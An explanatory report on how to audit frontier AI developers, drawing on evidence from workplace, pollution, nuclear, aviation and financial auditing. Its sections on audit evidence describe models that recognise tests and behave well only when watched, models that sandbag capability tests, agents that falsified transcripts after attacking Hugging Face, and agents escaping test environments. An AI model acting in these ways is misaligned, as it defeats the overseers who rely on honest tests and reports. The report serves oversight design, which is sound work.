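The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after regulators fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

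Levine describes the study as a randomized trial, but a U.S. Department of Labor review rates its causal evidence only "moderate". The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency drew its random sample, so they built the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to go ahead with each inspection. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

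The same researchers later studied a federal programme that held a lottery among some of the country's most hazardous workplaces to decide which to inspect, with less impressive results. Among the 13,251 workplaces in the sample, those picked had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work over the year of the inspection and the next three, according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

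The 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors reached only about 80% of the workplaces the lottery picked and also visited 24% of the others within three years. Dividing 3% by the difference between those shares gives a rough estimate of 5% per inspection. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a higher figure for the same programme: 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. The 3% deserves more weight than either estimate because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance.

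Inspections therefore probably prevent some injuries, but not most. Neither study measured how much the threat of an inspection improves workplaces that never get one, and this effect could be large. Both studies covered government inspectors who visit in person and can impose penalties, so a private auditor who mostly reads documents may have less effect.

Johnson and colleagues also estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were likely to prevent the most. This is good evidence for risk-led planning, but the researchers needed data from thousands of workplaces to identify the right ones, and no such data exist for AI developers.

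### Rules on technology, performance and management

Workplace inspectors can often check for something specific, such as a guard on a saw, whereas the state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to write a plan and follow it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of rule by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical, except for the last.

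| Type of rule | What the regulator specifies | Industrial example | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Equipment or steps | Install a particular pollution filter | Keep model weights on machines with no internet connection |
| Performance | The result | Keep workers' exposure to a chemical below a limit | Refuse 99.9% of a set of weapons questions |
| Management | How the firm plans | Analyse food hazards, then write a plan to control them | Publish a safety framework and follow it |

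Performance rules work well when the regulator can measure results cheaply, since firms can then find the least expensive way to achieve them. Technology rules suit an industry whose firms are similar and change slowly. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management rules make the most sense when neither condition holds. Firms know far more about their own processes than the regulator does, and management rules force them to use that knowledge for the public's benefit.

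Frontier AI fits this description well. A regulator can't measure the risk of catastrophe, and a technology rule written for this year's models may be useless for next year's. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that the conditions that make other rules impractical also make it hard to tell whether a firm's management is good. A regulator who doesn't know which safeguards a developer needs will struggle to judge the developer's plan for choosing them.

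### Do planning laws work?

The best evidence on management rules comes from pollution control. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied laws on toxic chemicals that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. The laws required each plant to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, Bennear compared changes at plants subject to these laws with changes at other plants. Plants under the laws made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, instead of just treating the waste.

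The states chose whether to pass these laws, so other changes in those states at the same time could explain part of the difference. Plants also reported their own releases, and a pound of a mild chemical counted the same as a pound of a deadly one. Still, comparing plants under different laws is much more informative than watching one state improve. For example, Massachusetts credits its planning law with helping to cut toxic emissions by 87% during the 1990s, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that other New England states without comparable programmes also did better than the national average.

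Massachusetts doesn't require firms to carry out their plans, but planning might still help because firms discover that they can save money by wasting less of a chemical. An AI developer might similarly discover that fixing common failures that annoy its customers saves money. It is less likely to find that preventing a catastrophe saves money this year, so a law that required AI developers only to plan would probably achieve less.

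The evidence from food safety is harder to interpret. In the late 1990s, American regulators began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points in production where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, monitor it and record what they did when something went wrong. Salmonella in officials' meat samples then fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. However, when officials examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations at 44, 42 of which hadn't finished analysing their hazards. Perhaps even an incomplete plan prevents a lot of contamination, or perhaps salmonella fell for other reasons. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison can't show which.

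Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. The federal rules on chemical accidents can't explain the early part of that fall, because the first rule dates from 1992 and the second from 1996.

### Firms that volunteer may already be safer

Many firms adopt a management system voluntarily and have an outsider certify it. Certified firms often have better records, but they may have been better to begin with.

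Levine shows how misleading this can be using the Voluntary Protection Programs, through which the US government recognises workplaces with good safety management. Members have far fewer injuries than the average for their industries, but they must have a below-average injury rate to join and remain. If 100 average firms adopted the recommended methods and the methods did nothing, some firms would still have fewer injuries over the next two years by luck, and only those firms could join. The members would then appear to have started out average and improved after adopting the methods.

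Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing certified firms with similar uncertified ones. In 2010, Levine and Toffel did this for ISO 9001, a popular quality management standard, using data on nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The certified firms grew faster and were less likely to go out of business. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs didn't. Still, a capable new manager might have sought the certificate and also improved the firm in other ways.

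Selection can also work in the opposite direction. After a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the chemical industry expanded a programme called Responsible Care. It requires managers to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan, train employees and explain the risks to people nearby (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). King and Lenox found in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Joining improved a firm's image, and the programme then had no outside audits or real penalties, so it appealed to firms that didn't plan to change much.

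Connecticut's voluntary pilot for AI verification could run into either problem. If more companies apply than the verifiers can handle, the state could choose among them by lottery, then compare later injuries and privacy breaches at the companies selected and those not selected. This would show the effect of verification better than comparing volunteers with companies that didn't apply.

### Audits that certify paperwork

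The accounting scholar Michael Power made the best-known case against audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that people demand audits of work whose quality is hard to observe. Auditors can't inspect all of the work, so they inspect the organisation's own system for controlling it. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit and that produce a lot of records. The auditor then certifies the system, and people feel reassured even if the work is no better. When something goes wrong, people usually call for more audits.

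American food inspection fits this description well in its first years under the new rules. Inspectors visited each fish processor about once a year. On around half of these visits, the production line they had chosen wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. Meat plants had government inspectors on site all the time, but these inspectors could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans. Firms also had little reason to list a hazard that an inspector would never have noticed, especially if it was expensive to fix.

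The best reply to Power is that audits can do more than generate paperwork. Injuries in California fell after inspectors visited, and plants in the Gujarat experiment cut their pollution once auditors had a reason to report honestly. In both cases someone examined the machines or the smoke directly, and the state could act on what they found. Written plans are useful too, because they give a reviewer something to criticise. Officials could establish that 42 meat plants had incomplete hazard analyses only because the plants had to put their analyses in writing.

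But this reply relies on measurable injuries and pollution. If audits of AI developers turned into an exchange of documents, there might be no outcome data to expose the problem. The auditor's own tests would have to expose it, so auditors have good reason to rerun evaluations and to attack filters instead of only reading about them.

### What nuclear, chemical and aviation regulators add to audits

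Industries that can cause disasters combine periodic audits with other oversight. A nuclear plant, for example, needs a licence before it can operate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at each operating plant so they can see routine work that visitors would not be shown. Operators must report performance indicators and events that could compromise security, and the NRC concentrates its inspections on plants with recurring or serious problems (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND, 2025).

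Inspectors can miss serious problems even when they are permanently stationed at a site. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel over several years before workers discovered the hole in 2002. The NRC had inspectors at the plant the whole time. Coglianese and Lazer suggest matching the frequency of visits to what the regulator needs to see. An occasional visit is enough to confirm that a company has installed expensive equipment, but habits such as cleaning need almost constant observation, because staff may keep them up only while the inspector is there. By this reasoning, an auditor of an AI developer could check the design of a secure server once a year but would need to be present much more often to learn how engineers respond to alerts.

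Large users of dangerous chemicals must analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures and arrange a compliance audit every three years. Environmental officials can also inspect without warning. BP's refinery in Texas City had been subject to the audit requirement for over a decade when it exploded in 2005.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an airliner before it can carry passengers. Airlines and manufacturers must report certain defects, and a separate agency investigates accidents. Frontier AI developers in the United States don't need anyone's approval to release a model, and no independent body has a standing duty to investigate when a model causes harm.

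It is hard to say how much each of these measures contributes. The US began stationing inspectors at commercial nuclear power plants in the late 1970s and has had one major accident at such a plant since then, at Three Mile Island in 1979, so nobody can compare meltdown rates with and without inspectors. Aviation has had many more accidents to learn from, but regulators changed many things at once, and aircraft improved too.

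### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of the approving for the 737 MAX, which entered service in May 2017.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let a single sensor trigger it. An international panel that reviewed the certification in 2019 found that information about the system had reached the FAA in fragments, so officials were not fully aware of how it worked. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. In March 2019, the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing another 157.

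Letting Boeing certify its own work was partly to blame for the 737 MAX crashes, since its employees had a schedule to meet and an employer to please. But the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became extremely safe. Delegation was especially dangerous here because the FAA had an outdated picture of a critical system and didn't know it was outdated. An auditor of an AI developer could easily end up in the same position by approving a safety case for one version of a model just before the company trains it further or gives it new tools. After the crashes, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gave the agency more control over who could act on its behalf.

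The 737 MAX flew for 17 months before its first crash. FAA analysts then estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. No rule required the agency to act on this estimate. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened before the fix was ready.

Investigators could at least recover the flight recorders, trace both crashes to the same software and ground every aircraft that used it. A dangerous AI model would be harder to withdraw from use, because nobody can recall copies of its weights that are already public or stolen.

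### Security rules and self-reported compliance

Protecting model weights from theft is the part of AI safety that most resembles work in other industries. Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in American security rules for chemical sites, the electric grid, nuclear plants, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They could not firmly conclude which approach produces the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the covered organisations are. They rate mandatory government standards for AI developers "high" on security, but this is their judgement of a hypothetical scheme.

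Their evidence is much stronger on whether organisations comply when nobody checks. The Department of Defense used to let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that they were not consistently following the rules. Some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Health regulators also relied mainly on self-assessments at first and discovered widespread violations once they started auditing.

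Outside checks can be poor too. Merchants that accept payment cards have to pass automated security scans, but some of the scanners failed to detect known weaknesses, so insecure businesses got certificates. Regulators may also lack staff. The office that enforces American health privacy rules oversees more than a million organisations, but its number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point it had only 60.

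Reliability standards for electricity companies were voluntary for decades, and some companies never fully complied with them. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The White House Accord is also voluntary.

These cases support independent audits over self-reporting, but they are about whether firms follow rules. They don't establish how many break-ins the rules prevent.

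### What carries over to frontier AI

Researchers would not know that inspections reduce injuries if injuries were rare. Suppose they divided AI developers into two equal groups, and audits halved the rate of catastrophe in one of them. They would need about 70 catastrophes across the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, even if every catastrophe were independent. To detect a 10% reduction, they would need about 2,800. The federal inspection trial had far more data, since its results imply around 20 serious injuries per workplace over four years, but its findings were still ambiguous.

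Audits of AI developers may still work. An inspector who notices a missing saw guard can prevent an injury even if nobody counts injuries, and an auditor who notices that nobody reads the alerts at night may prevent an AI from escaping. But the inspector knows to look for the guard because saws have injured so many people, while an AI auditor often has to guess which practices matter.

The findings should carry over best to areas with agreed standards, such as controlling access to model weights, where auditors can rely on decades of computer security experience. They carry over less well to tests for dangerous goals, because experts still disagree about what makes a good test, and strictly enforcing a bad one wouldn't help.

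Aviation's approach also depends on stable technology. A slow and expensive FAA review is worthwhile because manufacturers may build thousands of nearly identical aircraft from an approved design, and airlines may fly them for decades. An AI model may be out of date within months. Regulators could still approve what changes more slowly, such as a developer's containment system or release procedure, as long as the developer had to report any change that might undermine the approval.

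Regulators could also run experiments like California's to test whether audits improve AI controls, though they couldn't test whether audits prevent catastrophes. There are too few frontier developers to divide into groups, but each one has many teams. A regulator could have auditors make surprise visits to a random half of a developer's teams, then compare the share of improper grants of access to sensitive systems in each half. If the visits cut that share from 5% to 2.5%, a sample of about 900 grants from each half would probably be enough to detect the change. The two halves would have to be reasonably separate, since a team that hears about a visit to another team may tighten its own controls.

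## What each kind of audit evidence can establish

Auditors can count improper grants of access fairly easily because these grants leave records. Much of what the public wants to know about an AI developer leaves no such records, so auditors have to work out what each piece of evidence can support before relying on it.

Take a single control. Software raises an alert when an AI agent tries to leave its test environment, and an engineer on call has to respond within ten minutes. The developer could make four claims about it:

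- **It exists.** The developer has installed the software and has someone on call every night.
- **It is well designed.** If everyone follows the plan, it will catch the main ways an agent could get out.
- **It worked all year.** The software was running, and engineers responded in time.
- **It is enough.** With this control in place, the risk that an agent escapes and does serious harm is low.

Each claim can be true while the one below it is false. The table lists the usual kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

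| Evidence | What it supports best | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Company statements | The control exists | The speaker may be mistaken, out of date or selective |
| Documents | The control exists, and its design makes sense | Staff may not follow them |
| Interviews | Staff know about the control and use it | Staff may be afraid, well rehearsed or poorly informed |
| Sampled logs | The control worked throughout a period | Nobody logs the events that the system can't see |
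| Re-running the developer's tests | The reported results are real | A badly designed test gives the same wrong answer twice |
| The auditor's own attacks | The design holds up against a skilled opponent | The attackers may lack skill or time, or the model may recognise the test |
| Continuous monitoring | The control still works after the auditor's visit | The monitor has blind spots, and someone may tamper with it |

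The ranking is a rough guide, because the strength of evidence depends on the claim. If the auditor stages an escape in June, the result shows better than any log whether the software can detect a clever agent, but the log is better evidence of whether the software was switched on in March.

The evidence in the table cannot establish on its own that a control is enough. The auditor also needs an argument about which threats matter and what would happen if the control failed.

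### Statements, documents and interviews

A signed statement from an executive is poor evidence that a control works. It is useful mainly because it makes the company accountable for the claim later, especially where the law forbids false statements about risk.

Documents are better evidence of design than of practice. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, points out that documents show how a company intended a system to work, not how it works in operation. But a reviewer can find flaws in a test plan that wouldn't be obvious from the results. For example, a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. A test can also be too easy to separate today's models from dangerous ones, or too hard to reveal a danger that already exists.

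A certificate often only summarizes this kind of evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that auditors for this standard check whether management processes exist, but not whether the staff understand what they are building.

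Interviews can reveal that staff ignore a written procedure. Interviews are more useful when the auditor asks people in different jobs about the same event. Kim and colleagues wrote a separate set of questions for each group involved with an AI system, from leaders to the people the system affects. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. Neither organization is much like a frontier developer, where staff may have more confidential information to protect.

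A newer problem is that honest, cooperative employees may not know the answers to an auditor's questions. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also quote an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". An engineer who approved code without understanding it can tell an auditor that a review took place, but not whether the code is safe.

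Bodkin and colleagues propose to test this directly. In a "comprehension audit", an independent examiner picks a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and questions the people responsible for it without letting them use AI. Between them, they must deeply understand its design and how the code behaves, and understand the results well. They don't have to explain the model's inner workings, since nobody in the industry can do that well. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can explain it.

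The proposal has no track record yet, and a team could understand its work perfectly and still build something dangerous. But the proposal would make interviews much more informative, because an engineer couldn't pass by describing the official process.

### Logs and repeated tests

An auditor can use a random sample of logs to put a limit on how often a control failed during a period, as with the 59 release decisions. Logs are weaker evidence of events the system wasn't built to record. If an agent leaves through a route the alert software doesn't monitor, the log will contain no alert and therefore no late response. An auditor can find some of these cases by comparing records that separate teams keep, such as the alerts and the network traffic.

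An auditor can also re-run the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring. The Frontier Model Forum suggests focusing on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It notes that re-running tests often reveals mistakes in the original run, biased scoring, or answers that change a lot when a prompt is reworded slightly.

An auditor who reruns a developer's test will rarely get exactly the same result, because models' answers vary at random. Suppose the developer reports that a model completed 48 of 100 dangerous tasks, just below the developer's threshold of 50, and the auditor gets 52. Chance could easily explain a difference of four tasks, so it isn't evidence that the developer lied. The auditor should report that the model is too close to the threshold for this test to show whether it is above or below.

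An auditor who reruns a developer's test and gets exactly the same result has confirmed the reported number, but not that the test measures the right thing.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack on a safeguard gives an auditor much more information than an unsuccessful one. One working bypass proves that the safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful attack might mean either that the safeguard is strong or that the attackers weren't good enough.

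When an auditor tries and fails to get a model to demonstrate a dangerous capability, the failure is some evidence that the model lacks it, although the Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety arguments. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the auditor was to find the capability if the model had it.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can guide someone through a dangerous experiment. If the model has this capability, one team would find it 80% of the time and another only 20% of the time (these figures are invented). The auditor's estimate should fall to about 8% if the stronger team finds nothing, but only to about 26% if the weaker team finds nothing. Both teams could truthfully report that they "found no evidence" of the capability.

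Auditors should therefore try to measure how good their own searches are. For example, a developer could train several models to reveal a harmless hidden skill only in unusual circumstances, and mix them with ordinary models. If the auditors find the skill in only three of ten models that have it, readers will know not to rely much on their failure to find anything in the real model. The test will still overstate the auditors' ability if real dangerous capabilities are harder to find than planted ones.

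A finding of absence also gets weaker with time, because users may discover better prompts or connect the model to new tools. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that people may find the most dangerous attacks only after release, when many more of them are looking.

Capability tests also don't establish how much risk a model poses. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, reported that attendees at a discussion of evaluation noted that evaluations don't always measure risk, citing public benchmark scores as an example. A model that can write malicious software is more dangerous if criminals can use it freely than if only ten monitored researchers can. The auditor therefore has to investigate access, safeguards and likely attackers separately.

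### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. But a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it thinks someone is checking. This possibility was one reason METR doubted whether Anthropic's tests would have revealed dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4.6. A model could also "sandbag", or do badly on purpose in a capability test, to avoid triggering extra safeguards.

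A large set of tests can provide little evidence if the model recognises most of them as tests. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 test scenarios. By the rule of three, its rate of misbehaviour in similar real situations is probably below 0.3%. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only about 100 tests provide evidence about real situations, and the limit rises to 3%. If it recognises 99%, the limit is 30%. Making the tests harder to recognise would be a much more efficient remedy than running more of the same kind.

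The auditor also needs to know how often the model detects that it is being tested, which is hard to measure because a model may detect a test without giving any sign of it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and auditors read it for signs that the model recognizes a test or has bad intentions. But this reasoning isn't a complete record of how the model reached its answer. If a developer trains a model to avoid suspicious statements, the model may stop making them without changing what it does. Auditors also can't assume an agent's account of its own work is accurate, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July falsified their transcripts.

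A model's written reasoning is worth reading because it may include a plan to cheat, which would be a serious problem. If the reasoning contains nothing suspicious, the auditor has learned much less and should check the model's actions against records that it couldn't edit.

Auditors can get better evidence by building tests from records of real work, so that the scenarios look less artificial, and by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also look for signs of sandbagging that don't appear in its answers. None of these methods is reliable enough to settle the question alone.

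Developers can also spoil a test, even by accident, by training on its questions. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's private tests without permission. The auditor can plant distinctive text among the questions. If a later model can repeat that text, it was probably trained on the test.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

To judge a favourable conclusion, a reader needs to know which of these kinds of evidence the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as a shorthand for this. At the lower levels, the auditor accepts more without verifying it. They also give their own cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

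| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Can't detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an ordinary interface, with filters on or off, plus a little internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take special skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
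| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems, unredacted safety cases, samples of logs, and staff from several departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment, and major training runs that the company didn't disclose | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
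| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware, and visits at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The paper's sample conclusions become much stronger as the level rises. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm that the company's own capability results were reproducible and that it followed its release procedure for one model. At AAL-3, the auditor could state that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. At AAL-4, the auditor could vouch that the company had followed restrictions on dangerous training, even if it had tried hard to evade them.

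The biggest step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the two lower levels, the auditor looks for mistakes and assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. An auditor at AAL-2 could correctly report that a developer followed its release procedure while the developer was secretly training another model. Brundage and colleagues link AAL-4 to treaties, because a rival government would assume the worst about the company.

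They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and perhaps AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. METR's long assessments inside developers in 2026 were a step towards AAL-2. In Illinois, the highest fine for a first violation is $1 million, so an AAL-2 audit could cost a developer more than the fine for skipping its audit.

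A high level doesn't mean a company is safe. An auditor with excellent access could be very confident that the safeguards are terrible. The levels also mostly describe time and access, so a mediocre team could spend months inside a company and find less than an excellent team would in three weeks.

A single level can also hide big differences within an audit, since an auditor might have full access to the models but be unable to interview anyone about security. Giving each main claim its own level would be better, though it would make the summary longer.

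### Right about a part, wrong about the company

An auditor with strong evidence can still make abstraction errors. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds, and more testing of the same system won't fix any of them.

An auditor who examines only a developer's flagship model may be seeing its best-behaved system. The developer may have dozens of models, including unfinished versions, previews for partners and custom models for particular customers, and may have copied some of them to data centres that its customers control. The auditor therefore needs a full inventory, and can compare it with records of computing use to see whether a large model is missing.

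**Changed configurations.** A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, filters, memory and tools, which a developer can change without retraining the model. If the developer adds internet browsing a week after the auditor tests the model, the audit's conclusion may no longer hold. The auditor should record the exact configuration tested and check that it matches the one in use.

An AI system can be unsafe even when each part passes a safety test. A model might refuse to plan a cyberattack but answer six harmless-looking questions in separate chats. Each answer would pass a test on its own, but a simple program could combine them into a plan. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk, because a model with worrying tendencies may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls. The auditor therefore has to test the whole system doing realistic tasks.

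A company might protect its public service with strict logins, usage limits and monitoring, but store its model weights on a poorly protected research server. A thief would attack the server, so excellent test results for the public service provide no evidence about the risk of weight theft.

Continuous monitoring is most useful for detecting configuration changes. Brundage and colleagues propose using software to check the live service for changes between the auditor's reviews. Each conclusion would come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as a particular model version. If one of those conditions changed, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level.

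Reviewing a system again after a large enough change would be a big improvement on letting people keep quoting an outdated report. However, nobody has agreed on how large the change should be. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates, and if it is too high, many small changes could add up to a very different system without triggering a review.

### AEF-1 and the Frontier Model Forum's view

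Existing standards for outside evaluators are much less ambitious than the higher assurance levels. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a voluntary checklist that evaluators can use to show they had a basic degree of independence, access and transparency. The evaluator's pay can't depend on the results, and the evaluator must be free to choose its methods. It must also disclose conflicts of interest, limits on its access and restrictions on what it can publish. Readers of an evaluation that followed AEF-1 should therefore learn whether the developer could have blocked its publication.

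AEF-1 covers access to AI systems, data and documents, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluation can therefore meet the standard without producing much evidence about whether staff follow their procedures. Meeting AEF-1 is a good sign that an evaluation was fair, but it doesn't make the evaluation an audit of the company.

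The Frontier Model Forum takes an even narrower view. Its report explicitly leaves out broader auditing and checks on compliance with regulations, and gives outside assessors three possible jobs:

- **Confirmation.** They check the developer's own work by repeating tests, reviewing methods or examining the argument that the model is safe.
- **Robustness.** They apply their own methods, including attacks, to see whether the developer's conclusions hold up.
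- **Supplementation.** They lend the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, for example by designing a biology test.

Developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, and share only the information the assessors need. This narrow approach has some advantages, because there are few qualified assessors, developers know their own systems best, and a limited task done well is more useful than a vague review of everything.

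The approach suits the forum's member companies, since an assessor who sees only what a developer selects can't rule out problems elsewhere. Supplementation gives the public no assurance, because the assessor is helping the developer do its own work. An assessor who designed a test shouldn't later judge whether it was good enough.

Governments are also writing guidance for third-party evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the EU and nine countries, including the United States and Britain. Shared methods would make it easier to compare different evaluators' results.

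### Wording a conclusion

Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, the right opinion depends on whether the auditor found a problem or lacked evidence, and on how far the effects spread. The standard covers financial statements, but an auditor of AI developers could adapt it as follows.

| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a failure | **Qualified opinion.** The developer skipped a required test for two minor products | **Adverse opinion.** The developer skipped the test for most of its major models |
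| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | **Qualified opinion.** Records are missing for one customer's model | **Disclaimer of opinion.** The developer has no reliable records of its releases |

A failure is material if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the report. The current Irish version of the standard, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), counts a problem as pervasive if it isn't confined to specific items, affects a substantial proportion of the whole, or involves a missing or faulty disclosure that is fundamental to users' understanding.

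Auditors of AI developers shouldn't put much weight on the proportion of releases with lapses. If a developer skips a test for one release out of 400, and that release is its most capable model, an adverse opinion may well be right.

The American standard, PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), also regulates the wording of a qualified opinion. It must contain "except" or "exception", because phrases such as "subject to" aren't clear or forceful enough. The exception has to be about what the auditor may have missed, not the limit on the auditor's work. An AI auditor could write:

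> In our opinion, except for the possible effects of any lapses in releases to government customers, whose records we could not examine, the developer complied in all material respects with its rule to finish test X before each release between January and June.

A reader can tell from this which rule the auditor checked, for which months, and where a problem could remain. A reader would learn almost nothing from "We found the developer's testing to be robust, subject to the limits of our review."

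An opinion about risk needs more detail, because readers also need to know how hard the auditor looked. For example, the auditor might write that three specialists spent four weeks trying to get past the filters on a named version of a model and failed, and that they would probably have missed an attack that takes months to develop. Brundage and colleagues also want the full report to cover what the auditor excluded and why, the assurance level, the reasoning behind each conclusion, and recommendations for fixing problems.

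Some details have to stay private. A paper from Canada's AI safety institute, as described by UK AISI, argues that evaluators should clearly state a test's purpose and methods but withhold dangerous data and working attacks. An auditor can usually publish the number of attacks, the time they took and how many succeeded, but withhold the attacks.

If an auditor gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on a company's financial statements as a whole, the IAASB doesn't allow a clean opinion on one part of them under the same accounting rules in the same report. The equivalent in AI would be a report in which the auditor disclaimed an opinion on a developer's safety practices but gave a clean opinion on its chatbot, which the developer would naturally quote.

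The IAASB allows an auditor to give different opinions under different sets of rules. By analogy, an auditor could report that a developer complied with its own framework and also that the remaining risk is too high, as long as the report clearly separates the two criteria.

### Evidence that doesn't exist yet

The PCAOB's standard distinguishes uncertainty about the future from a limit on the auditor's work. This suggests that an auditor need not always disclaim an opinion on catastrophic risk, even though nobody knows whether a catastrophe will happen.

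Suppose a company is facing a lawsuit during an audit. Conclusive evidence of the outcome can't exist yet, so its absence isn't a reason to withhold an opinion. Management has to estimate the effect on the accounts or explain why it can't, and the auditor judges whether the evidence that is available, or should be, supports management's analysis. But if the auditor can't get relevant evidence because management withheld it or didn't keep it, a qualified opinion or a disclaimer is appropriate.

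An AI auditor can make the same distinction between evidence that can't exist yet and evidence the developer didn't keep. Nobody can produce a record of next year's attacks, so a developer shouldn't fail its audit for lacking one. But a developer can keep its monitoring logs. If it deletes them after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in December can't check how the monitoring worked in January, and should issue a qualified opinion or disclaim an opinion.

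The analogy is imperfect because a court will eventually decide the lawsuit, whereas nobody may ever learn how good an estimate of catastrophic risk was. An AI auditor who accepts management's estimate should warn readers of this.

### What to infer from refused access

A developer may refuse to show an auditor something important, such as the records of its internal models. If a company's management does this after an audit has begun, the IAASB requires the auditor to take several steps:

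1. Ask management to remove the restriction.
2. If management refuses, tell the board and look for another way to get the evidence.
3. If there isn't one, give a qualified opinion when the possible effects are material but confined.
4. If the effects could be pervasive, withdraw from the audit. If that isn't practicable or legal, disclaim an opinion.

The second step can allow an audit to continue, because a restriction matters only if the auditor can't get enough evidence another way. If a developer won't hand over its records, the auditor might be able to inspect them on the developer's own computers. The PCAOB has a stricter rule for restrictions that remain. If the client has significantly limited the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

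Brundage and colleagues cite both standards when they recommend that auditors draw "adverse inferences" from unjustified refusals. This goes somewhat further than the standards, neither of which treats a refusal as proof of wrongdoing. An adverse opinion requires evidence of an actual failure. The IAASB notes, however, that a restriction may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk and the decision whether to continue.

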